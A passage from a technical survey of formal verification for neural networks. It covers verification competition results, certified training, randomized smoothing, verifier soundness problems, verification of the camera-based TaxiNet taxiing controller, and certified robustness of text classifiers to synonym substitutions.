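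Several units can also be enclosed together, so that the region captures how their outputs depend on one another. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that this doesn't remove the barrier in general, even with ideal regions for any fixed number of units and layers. But adding a moderate number of suitable units to a network can make the joint analysis exact, which is an advantage over the triangle.

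These theorems are about exact bounds, but a proof of robustness only needs bounds that are tight enough. Baader, Mirman and Vechev had already proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020) that any continuous function can be closely approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are as accurate as desired. Such a network may be impractically large, and training may not find it. The theorems therefore don't limit certified accuracy, but they do explain why tools need to split the problem into cases as well as use better relaxations. For the maximum, one split is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1, because the output is b if b ≥ a and a otherwise.

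### Competition results

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* includes a table of the number of inputs in each set of problems. Here are some of them with α,β-CROWN's results:

| Problem set | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
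| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| MetaRoom camera movements | 5,376 | 100 | 94 | 5 | 99% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| VGG16 | about 150,000 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 100% |

The settled share doesn't fall steadily as the number of inputs rises, but input size may still matter, because the problem sets differ in other ways. VGG16, a classifier with 138 million parameters, has the largest input in the table, but some of its problems let only one pixel change, which makes them much more like problems with a handful of inputs. The organisers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets removed the problems that simple bounds could already prove. The percentages therefore don't measure the share of image classification problems that tools can verify.

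A problem can be settled without the network being safe, as the traffic-sign result shows. The problems use three photographs for each of three networks and five radii. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to 43 of the 45, showing that the networks were fragile in those cases, and proved none. The networks' internal values are mostly restricted to +1 and −1 to save computation, and the result may not apply to other sign classifiers.

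The vision transformers are closest in design to language models, but they have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they correctly label only about 60% of unaltered images. Their designers also replaced a standard step that rescales the activations, to make verification easier. With a radius of 1/255 and 100 seconds for each problem, α,β-CROWN still left 75 of the 200 problems unsettled.

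In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%. Nearly a third of these problems were about a small text classifier with 30 inputs, so the overall rate is a poor measure of performance on images. Vibecheck, a verifier that a team at Stony Brook University created in two months using the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools use linear bounds and branch and bound, as in the previous year.

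### Training networks to be verifiable

Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for having tight bounds. *Certified training* does. It includes the computed worst-case bounds in the quantity that training minimises, which tends to produce networks that are easier to verify but less accurate. For a new set of problems in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks this way. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each image. The results, which Ladner and colleagues include in their report, were:

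| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

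The first two rows show that certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but it has more than twice as many timeouts. If every timed-out image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%, so we can't tell from these runs which network is more robust.

The 2,994 attempts that timed out after 1,000 seconds each took almost 35 days of computing time alone. This may be acceptable for a test set, but 1,000 seconds is too long for a vehicle to check whether the label of a new photograph is stable.

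### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* gives up on analysing the network's layers and changes the classifier instead. To label an image x, it adds random noise to every pixel value, runs the original network on the result, repeats this many times and takes the most common label. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the most common label can't change within the ℓ₂ radius

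R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability of the top label under the noise, p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If p_B is unknown, we can replace it with its upper bound, 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy images by d/σ standard deviations. For a given p_A, the top label loses its majority after the smallest movement when the network's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to that movement. If p_A is 0.99, this flat boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, so the top label keeps its majority until the centre has moved at least that far, whatever the shape of the network's actual boundary.

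With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. On a photograph with 150,528 values, this is enough to change one value from 0 to 1, but not two. If an attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can change by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is roughly three quarters of one brightness step. The ℓ₂ radius therefore guarantees only a very small ℓ∞ ball, which for a fixed R shrinks further as images get bigger.

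The exact value of p_A is unknown, so the method estimates a lower limit from samples, and the certificate is statistical. For example, if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is about 3.8σ. Doubling that radius with the same noise would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ copies. More noise also increases the radius, but it hides the content of the image, so the network makes more mistakes.

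The method works for any network that can run on noisy images, including ones far too large for α,β-CROWN. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by first removing the noise with an image-generating model. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by only a third of a brightness step. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so a system that runs the original network once to save time has no guarantee.

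### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A network can have a similar guarantee without random noise if its scores can't change quickly. Its *Lipschitz constant* L is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If an image moves by an ℓ₂ distance d, the list of scores moves by at most Ld, and the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 Ld. So if the top score is m higher than the second, the label can't change within a radius of m/(√2 L). With L = 1 and m = 1, the radius is about 0.71.

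L is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' stretching factors gives an easy upper bound, but it is often too high because different layers stretch different directions. This happens even in the absolute-value network. Its first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and the sum at the end can stretch them by √2 again. The product is 2, although the absolute value never changes faster than x. For ten layers with a factor of 2 each, the product is 1,024.

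*Lipschitz-bounded networks* avoid the problem by using layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs. A single run gives both the label and a certified radius, so the check is fast enough to use on new photographs. But the restriction makes the training data harder to fit and usually lowers accuracy. Smoothing is closely related, because the added noise limits how quickly the probabilities can change. In the smoothed classifier, Φ⁻¹(p_A) can fall by at most 1/σ for each unit of distance, which leads to the formula for R.

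### The verified network and the deployed one

A correct proof may apply to a slightly different system from the one in use. Alberti and colleagues point out that many systems rescale an image before it reaches the network, and the specification often omits this step. Suppose the software divides every pixel value by 0.25. A change of 1/255 in the photograph, which is one brightness step, then becomes a change of 4/255 at the network's input. A proof of robustness for a radius of 1/255 at that input therefore covers changes of only a quarter of a step in the photograph. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so for them the proof covers only the original photograph.

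Verifiers also have bugs. In 2025, a problem set called SoundnessBench contained 50 false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find with standard searches. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the set, found counterexamples to all 50. But NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the properties as proved, and another tool, CORA, reported 18. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

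Rounding makes it harder to tell which answer is wrong. In 2025, the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. On the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, the tool NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. These add up to 219, so at least 19 problems had contradictory answers that both counted as correct. When the organisers rescored the results with a tolerance of one millionth, they marked 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong. NNV also uses a statistical method for some large networks, so some of its credited proofs may not have been strict proofs.

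Since 2026, a counterexample has had to lie exactly within the specified inputs, and one fixed software setup decides whether the output violates the property. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample receives points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed setup makes scoring reproducible but doesn't settle what happens on other machines.

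Szász and colleagues separate two kinds of soundness for this reason. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the result of exact arithmetic, and *practically sound* if they contain what the deployed network outputs. In their example, a sum comes out as 1 or 0 depending on the order of addition. A verifier that gets 1 is mathematically correct, but its bound is wrong for a device that outputs 0.

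In an ordinary network, such differences are usually tiny and matter only when two scores are almost equal. A proof that the correct score leads by more than any possible rounding error would also hold on the device. The danger is greater when the network's supplier has a reason to cheat, because they can choose weights that let a single rounding difference trigger completely different behaviour. To rule this out, a verifier must cover every order of operations the hardware might use, which Szász and colleagues consider much harder than bounding the exact result. Otherwise, the user has to fix the software and hardware in advance and verify that particular computation. Image classifiers trained in the usual way lack the whole-number weights that let Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid rounding.

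## TaxiNet, which steers an aircraft from camera images

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network from Boeing that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. From a camera image, it estimates how far the aircraft is from the line, in metres, and how far its heading deviates from the line's direction, in degrees. An ordinary controller then steers according to these two estimates. In a simplified version that several verification papers use, the steering angle is

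φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the sideways offset and θ is the heading error. If the aircraft is 2 metres off centre and parallel to the line, the formula gives −1.48 degrees, which turns it back towards the line.

The safety property is as easy to state as any for ACAS Xu. In the simplified version, the runway's edges are 10 metres from its centre, so p must stay between −10 and 10. The motion is also simple. In a short time Δt, an aircraft with speed v and a distance L between its front and back wheels changes p by vΔt sin θ and θ by (v/L)Δt tan φ. The inputs are harder to describe, because a single position on the runway can produce countless images, depending on the light, the weather and the skid marks on the ground. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to describe the range of real images mathematically.

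*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) explains why using a network to define the set of images to verify doesn't work. Suppose we want to prove that a network gives the right distance for every image of a car 5 metres ahead, and we define those images as the ones for which some network outputs "5 metres". If that is the network we are testing, the property is true by definition. If it is a different network, the property has to hold for every array of pixels that makes that network output "5 metres", including noise.

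Researchers have tried several ways to give such systems a small set of meaningful inputs again. Most of these methods replace the camera with a simpler model, called a *surrogate*.

### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a neural network that generates runway images. (Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, is a different researcher.) Their training images came from a flight simulator and show the view from the wing of a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. They shrank each image to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels, so the network that estimates p and θ has 128 inputs.

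The generator has only four inputs: p, θ and two *latent variables*, which are numbers without a fixed meaning. The latent variables allow it to draw different images for the same p and θ, for example with the dashes of the centre line in different places. During training, a second network learned to distinguish the generator's images from the simulator's, and the generator learned to produce images that the second network would mistake for the simulator's. Katz and colleagues then trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate the generator, because most verification tools can't handle more complex designs.

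Feeding the generator's images into the estimating network gives a single network with four inputs, which they verified in much the same way as a controller without a camera:

1. They divided the range of p (−11 to 11 metres) and θ (−30 to 30 degrees) into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, they computed the lowest and highest steering angles that could result from any state in the cell and any values of the latent variables.
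3. From these angles and the equations of motion, they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next.
4. They followed these transitions from cell to cell to see whether any path led off the runway.

They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting offset, provided that the heading error is reasonably small. The method couldn't determine whether this holds for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards and probably has no time to turn. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading error below 10 degrees, reaches a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

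The proof holds on a real runway only if the generator can produce every image that the camera could deliver from a given position. Katz and colleagues tested this by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. The test correctly ranked their generator above one that had learned to produce only the gaps between the dashes. But the distances weren't zero, so strictly speaking the proof may not cover even the training images. The generator has four inputs, so its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of images, and almost every possible image lies off that surface. One remedy would be to prove that the controller also tolerates small changes to each generated image, which Katz and colleagues left for future work.

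The covered set also depends on the researchers' judgement. In early results, the generator often produced faulty images when the latent variables were near −1 or 1, so Katz and colleagues restricted both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removed 36% of the possible combinations. Excluding faulty images is reasonable, but no formula determines where the cutoff should be.

All the training images come from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work. If snow covers the centre line, the camera produces an image unlike any the generator was trained to produce, and the proof doesn't apply. Katz and colleagues compared the generator only with the simulator, so it is also unknown how closely its images match those from a physical camera.

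### Tighter bounds and larger images

This method's bounds are loose for two reasons. First, it treats the ranges of positions and steering angles in a cell as independent. An aircraft at the left edge of a cell usually steers further right than one at the right edge, but the calculation also allows the opposite. Second, the method rounds the result up to whole cells after every step, and these rounding errors accumulate.

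Cai and colleagues addressed the first problem by tracking how steering depends on position. They addressed the second by joining two control steps into one larger network, which halved how often they had to round. For an aircraft starting in a single cell, the old method gave 55 possible cells after two steps, and the new one gave 25. The calculated region around the centre where the aircraft ends up shrank from 661 cells to 240.

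Cai and colleagues also applied the method to a car that has to brake behind a stationary vehicle. The generator for this system produces images with up to 24 times as many values as the runway images, and one version of the controller has transformer layers. The state is the car's distance and speed, which they divided into 10,000 cells. When the controller ran 20 times per second, simulations found crashes starting from 3,463 cells. Analysing one step at a time, they could not prove any of the other cells safe. A slow car covers much less than one cell in a twentieth of a second, but the analysis rounds to whole cells, so in the calculation the car can move a whole cell closer at each step and eventually crash. When they analysed three steps together, they proved 2,669 cells safe, and 3,868 remained undecided.

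Running the controller only five times per second made it easier to verify, reducing the undecided cells to 3.5% of the total. It also made the braking slightly less safe, and simulations found crashes from 4.4% more cells.

The guarantee still applies only to generated images, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a system verified with the generator may be unsafe in the real world. In the braking system, the four latent variables range only from −0.01 to 0.01. Wider ranges, more latent variables and sharper images would require faster verification tools.

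### Images computed from geometry

A trained generator may be unable to produce some possible images, and it is hard to find out which. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) avoid this problem by using an explicit formula for the image. They tested the method on three standard control problems in simulation, not on TaxiNet.

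One of the problems is Acrobot, an arm with two linked parts. The image consists of separate objects, and the state determines where each appears. The first part rotates by an angle θ₁. The second part rotates by θ₂ and moves to the end of the first part, at (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the length of the first part in pixels.

If θ₁ lies between 45 and 50 degrees, some pixels may show either the arm or the background. For each object, an existing tool called DeepG bounds every pixel's value above and below by linear functions of the object's rotation and shift. Estornell and colleagues combine the objects, accounting for which are in front, and push the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. These bounds reflect how pixels change together as the arm moves, whereas each pixel in the MetaRoom problems from the verification competition has an independent range.

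If the formula for the image is right, the computed region contains every state the system can reach. Estornell and colleagues obtained useful bounds several steps ahead for colour images of 100 × 100 pixels (30,000 values). Computing the image bounds for Acrobot at this size took 26 seconds. The bounds became looser with each step and tended to be looser for larger images.

The formula fits the images in these tests because software draws them from a few known objects. The painted lines on a runway also follow geometric rules, but the formula would not include a shadow across them or a patch of snow. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a scene that can be divided into known objects, and that real use would need further guarantees about how closely the simulation matches reality.

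### Measured error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, don't describe the images at all. They worked with a full-size TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, and measured how often it makes each kind of error. To do this, they ran it on 11,108 images with known positions and sorted the offsets into five categories and the headings into three. For headings, the results were:

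| True heading | Network's estimate: left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Replacing the camera and the network with these probabilities turns the system into a *Markov chain*, in which the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. A probabilistic model checker can compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway (an offset of more than 8 metres) or turns too far (more than 35 degrees). This took less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps. The size of the neural network does not affect the computation time, because the model contains only the network's error rates.

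The published probabilities are enough to calculate the risk of turning too far within two steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. With probability 26.6%, wrong estimates cause the controller to turn right, leaving the aircraft right of the line and heading right. From there, wrong estimates cause another right turn with probability 3.7%, which the model counts as turning too far. The risk is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. (The risk of two left turns is negligible because the network almost never misclassifies a left heading.) The risk is high partly because the model has only three heading categories, so two turns in the same direction are enough to exceed the limit.

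Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that runs while the aircraft is moving. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to look for patterns in the network's internal values that accompanied large errors. If such a pattern appears, the system discards the image and takes another, and it stops after ten failures in a row. The check rejected 18% of the 11,108 images. On the rest, the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%, and the same hand calculation gives a two-step risk of 0.4%.

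The computed risk is valid only if the test images are independent, representative samples of what the camera will see and conditions don't change later. The model also draws a new random error at each step, whereas real errors may persist. For example, the network mistakes a straight heading for a left one 30.4% of the time. Three such errors in a row would have a probability of 2.8% if they were independent, but if low sun causes the error, it may recur in every image until the light changes. Similarly, the probability that the check fails ten times in a row is about 3 in 100 million if the failures are independent, but fog could cause all ten failures.

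The error rates are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals, but they couldn't go beyond a horizon of four steps within a two-hour limit. Even to reach four steps, they had to treat errors that never occurred in the data as impossible. The network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but the true rate of that error could still be as high as about 0.14%.

### Concepts as variables

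In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) looked for meaningful variables inside an image classifier instead of replacing the camera. Their specifications use everyday concepts, such as "if the network predicts *truck*, wheels are more strongly present than ears".

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, was used to measure how strongly a concept is present. It turns an image or a caption into a list of 512 numbers, called an *embedding*, and the embeddings of an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The direction for "metallic" is the average embedding of several captions that mention metallic objects.

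The classifier, ResNet18, also represents each image as 512 numbers, u, just before its final layer. Mangal and colleagues fitted a formula z = Mu + d that predicts CLIP's embedding z from u. If w and e are the directions for wheels and ears, both with length 1, the condition "wheels are more strongly present than ears" becomes

z · w > z · e

This is a linear inequality in u. ResNet18's final layer is linear too, so a solver can check a specification within seconds, without analysing the pixels or the earlier layers.

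A proof still needs a set of inputs. Mangal and colleagues took the photographs that the network classified as trucks and recorded the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 numbers. These ranges define a box that also contains many combinations no photograph produces, and the specifications generally failed somewhere inside it. Smaller boxes reduced the violations, but only three of the boxes for trucks and cars satisfied every specification, and each of those contained a single point.

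Even a successful proof would depend on CLIP's directions matching what people mean by the concepts, and on the formula predicting CLIP's embedding accurately. In tests on photographs from ten classes, most of the expected comparisons held, and the formula accounted for 79% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings. In one failure, ResNet18 misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP identified the plane from the photograph itself, but the embedding that the formula predicted from ResNet18's representation also resembled a ship. The concept check can therefore miss the error it should detect, because it derives the concepts from the network's own representation.

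Mangal and colleagues didn't apply the method to TaxiNet. The method may also suit TaxiNet less well, because "2 metres left of the line" is a measurement, while the concepts they tested describe objects and their visible attributes.

### A small module with its own sensors

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, define the safety property without reference to camera images. Their design, FEARL, divides a robot's control system into two networks. A large pretrained model summarises images and instructions in 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units receives this summary and readings from separate safety sensors, then chooses the robot's action.

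An indoor robot's sensor readings are the distances that a laser scanner measures in 11 directions across the half-circle in front of the robot. One of the five properties is that if the three leftmost distances are all at most 20 centimetres, the robot must not turn left or drive forward. The property has to hold for every possible summary, so it doesn't matter how badly the large model misreads an image.

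The verifier examines only the small network. It looks for regions of the input space where all the properties hold, but it guarantees only with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume violates a property. In simulation, it certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the input space, depending on the task. In the rest, a *shield* checks each action while the robot is running and replaces unsafe ones.

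With the shield, there were no violations in any of the simulated tasks, compared with rates of up to 2.7% without it. The shield usually reduced performance only slightly, but one version, built on an existing robot model, completed only 68.2% of its tasks instead of 80.1%. Corsi and colleagues then tested the design on a physical robot in 18 runs. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of them and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. This is a clear improvement, although 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%.

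The guarantee now depends on the laser scanner and on the list of properties. If the scanner gets no valid reading in some direction, the software enters the maximum distance of 3 metres, so a surface that reflects the laser away from the scanner can look like open space. Each property applies only when all the distances it mentions are short, so if a table leg straight ahead shortens only the middle distance, none of the five properties forbids driving into it. Corsi and colleagues also note that some dangers don't show up in such sensors at all, such as a glass placed too close to the edge of a table.

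For an aircraft, the equivalent would be a second instrument that measures the offset directly, such as satellite positioning. A small verified network could use that measurement to keep the aircraft on the taxiway even if TaxiNet's estimates were wrong.

### How strong the claims are

| Approach | Form of the claim | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Generator (Katz and colleagues, Cai and colleagues) | holds for every image the generator can draw | simulated runway, simulated braking |
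| Geometry (Estornell and colleagues) | holds for every image the formula allows | three simulated control problems |
| Error rates (Păsăreanu and colleagues) | a probability of failure | 11,108 images and a model of the aircraft |
| Concepts (Mangal and colleagues) | holds for every point in a box of embeddings | photographs from ten classes |
| Safety module (Corsi and colleagues) | holds for nearly all of a certified region, with a shield elsewhere | three simulated tasks and one physical robot |

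The geometric method gives the strongest mathematical guarantee, because its bounds hold for the whole range of states and don't depend on a trained model of the camera. It is also the hardest to apply to a runway, because someone would have to write a formula for everything the camera might see. The generator needs only example images, but it is harder to identify what it leaves out.

A probability of failure is a weaker claim than a proof that failure is impossible, but it is less sensitive to small mistakes in its assumptions. If the network's error rates are slightly higher than measured, the computed risk is slightly too low. With a proof over generated images, a single real image outside that set could lead to a steering angle that the proof doesn't cover. Measured error rates are therefore more useful for a network as large as the full TaxiNet, as long as the test images resemble those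 the camera captures in operation.

The safety module has the best evidence from physical tests, but that evidence is for a different claim. Corsi and colleagues show that a robot can avoid obstacles without relying on its image model. They don't show that the image model is right, and a robot could satisfy all of their properties while driving to the wrong place.

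## Text classifiers and proofs about synonyms

A classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative receives only the words. A review has no physical state behind it, unlike a TaxiNet image, which comes from an aircraft whose offset and heading a second instrument could measure. Text also has no natural perturbation ball, because changing a single word can reverse the correct label.

Some researchers allow each word to be replaced only with synonyms from a list for that word. Others prove that the label stays the same throughout a region of word or sentence embedding space.

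### Lists of allowed synonyms

A review with 20 replaceable words, each with five options including the original, has 5²⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁴, because the choices are independent. The synonym list makes these versions something like a factored state space, with 20 variables of five values each.

If the classifier added up a score for each word, 100 lookups would find the worst version, because the lowest-scoring option at each position gives the lowest total. Real networks combine the words in more complicated ways, so a verifier instead encloses the options at each position in a box, defined by the lowest and highest value of each number in the embeddings of the allowed words. Interval bounds computed from these boxes cover all 10¹⁴ versions at once.

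Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, applied this to IMDB film reviews. They allowed up to eight similar words as replacements for each word and used a language model to exclude any that made the text much less plausible. The median review had 10³¹ possible versions. (Robin Jia is not the Jia who worked with Rinard on ACAS Xu.)

The boxes also contain points that belong to no word. Suppose the embedding of "good" is (2, 1), the embedding of "fine" is (1, 2), and a review is positive if x₁ + x₂ − 2.5 is above zero. Both words score 0.5. But the box around them includes the corner (1, 1), which scores −0.5, so the proof fails even though the classifier is right about both words. These extra points can prevent a proof without ever making one unsound. Jia and colleagues therefore trained an extra layer that rearranges the embeddings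 so that boxes fit them better. Without it, they could not get the type of network that otherwise did best above 52.2% certified accuracy.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allowed at most three replacements per sentence. A box is too large for this limit because it allows every word to change at once. Huang and colleagues instead took each version with one replacement and moved it three times as far from the original sentence in embedding space, in the same direction. A version with three replacements is the average of three of these points, so the smallest convex shape containing the points and the original also contains every permitted version.

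Both groups trained with the computed bounds, as in certified training for images. The table compares their results with those of other kinds of training. "Withstood attack" is the share of test texts that the classifier got right and for which a search found no change that made it wrong.

| Task and training | Ordinary accuracy | Withstood attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB synonyms, ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
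| IMDB synonyms, certified | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Short reviews, up to 3 synonyms, ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Short reviews, up to 3 synonyms, certified | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Short reviews, up to 3 typos, ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Short reviews, up to 3 typos, trained on attacks | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Short reviews, up to 3 typos, certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

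The proofs for IMDB use interval bounds. For the short reviews, Huang and colleagues ran the classifier on every permitted version, at most 5,136 per review for synonyms and about 1.4 million for typos. The results showed that testing with an attack can be misleading. When tested this way, the classifier trained on attacks seemed almost as accurate with typos as without them, but the attack had missed a harmful typo for nearly half of all test reviews.

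Interval bounds are also fast to compute. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while the attack took over three hours. A website could run such a check on every new review, although the certificate would only show that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

### What the list leaves out

Similarity between words isn't transitive. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its allowed replacements, and those to their own replacements, 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary ended up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier therefore can't treat all linked words as the same word. For the same reason, a certificate for one review doesn't cover the reviews that result from replacing words a second time.

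The synonym list is part of the specification, so a proof can't reveal mistakes in it. One counterexample that Huang and colleagues found changes "fails loudly" to "fails aloud", which isn't natural English. A bad entry does more harm in tasks that depend on exact meaning. Replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another, and a classifier whose output provably stays the same will then be wrong about one of the two versions.

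Even a perfect synonym list covers only word replacements. "I liked this film" and "This film was a pleasure" have similar meanings, but word-by-word substitution can't turn one into the other. Jia and colleagues left word insertions and deletions for future work.

### Verifying small transformers

The networks of 2019 had few layers, and most had no attention. In a transformer, attention creates two difficulties for a verifier. The first is the *softmax*, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the resulting weights add up to 1. Suppose four words each have a score between 0 and 1. A word's weight is highest when its own score is 1 and the others are 0, where it equals e/(e + 3), or about 0.48. Interval bounds treat each weight separately, so they allow all four to be 0.48 at once, a total of 1.9.

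The second difficulty is that attention multiplies computed values together. If x and y lie between 0 and 1, then (1 − x)(1 − y) ≥ 0, which rearranges to the linear bound xy ≥ x + y − 1. At x = y = 0.5 the bound is 0, but the true product is 0.25. Each attention layer computes many such products, and the next layer starts from these loose bounds.

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi and colleagues derived linear bounds for both operations and verified transformers with around a million parameters. A year later, Bonaert and colleagues built DeepT, which uses zonotopes. In *NLP Verification* (2024), Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues survey the field and report that DeepT certifies larger regions and can handle much larger networks than the 2020 method. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) improved the bounds on the softmax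 and so proved more properties, including for a transformer that classifies film reviews.

Most of this work certifies a radius around the embeddings of the original words, not a list of synonyms. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), for example, looks for the largest radius within which a transformer's label can't change. The guarantee covers a synonym only if its embedding lies within that radius.

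For larger models, researchers use randomized smoothing. For text, the altered copies may have random synonyms in place of some words. Casadio and colleagues list applications to BERT, a Google transformer with about 110 million parameters, and to the chat model Alpaca, which has billions. As with images, the certificates are statistical and apply only to the vote over the altered copies.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) adds the noise to the network's internal representation of the text instead. It reports certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp reviews. Interval bounds gave no usable result for BERT because they grew exponentially with depth. An earlier smoothing method that replaces words at random gained some robustness, but ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82%. The IMDB result is only slightly higher than the 74.2%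 from 2019, though the word lists and test reviews may differ. The main progress since 2019 has been in model size.

### Regions of embedding space

Casadio and colleagues wanted to cover rewordings of whole sentences. They chose tasks where a mistake could matter. One classifier recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?", which some laws would require a chatbot to answer truthfully. Another recognises medical questions, which a chatbot might have to refuse.

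In the system Casadio and colleagues studied, an existing language model turns each sentence into an embedding, and a small network with 30 inputs classifies the embedding. They defined a region either by drawing a cube of fixed size around a sentence's embedding or by generating rewordings and drawing a box around their embeddings. They rotated the boxes to fit the data more tightly. They then used a verifier to try to prove that the small network gives the same label everywhere in the region.

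Such a proof covers points, almost none of which correspond to sentences. The *embedding gap* is the difference between a verified region and the real sentences it was meant to represent. The region may contain hardly any sentences apart from those used to draw it, and it may contain sentences with a different meaning. Nobody can inspect the region to find out, because an arbitrary point can't be turned back into text.

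To measure the first part, Casadio and colleagues generated thousands of altered sentences, with typos, changed words and (for the medical questions) rephrasings, and counted how many fell inside the regions. The results below are for ordinary training and ERAN, a verifier based on abstract interpretation:

| Regions | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: sentences inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: sentences inside |
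|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cubes (±0.005) | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Larger cubes (±0.05) | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| One box around the whole class, trimmed | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
| Boxes around rewordings | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The small cubes have a very high success rate, but they contain almost none of the altered sentences. For the medical questions, 989 cubes contained only ten of the 11,209.

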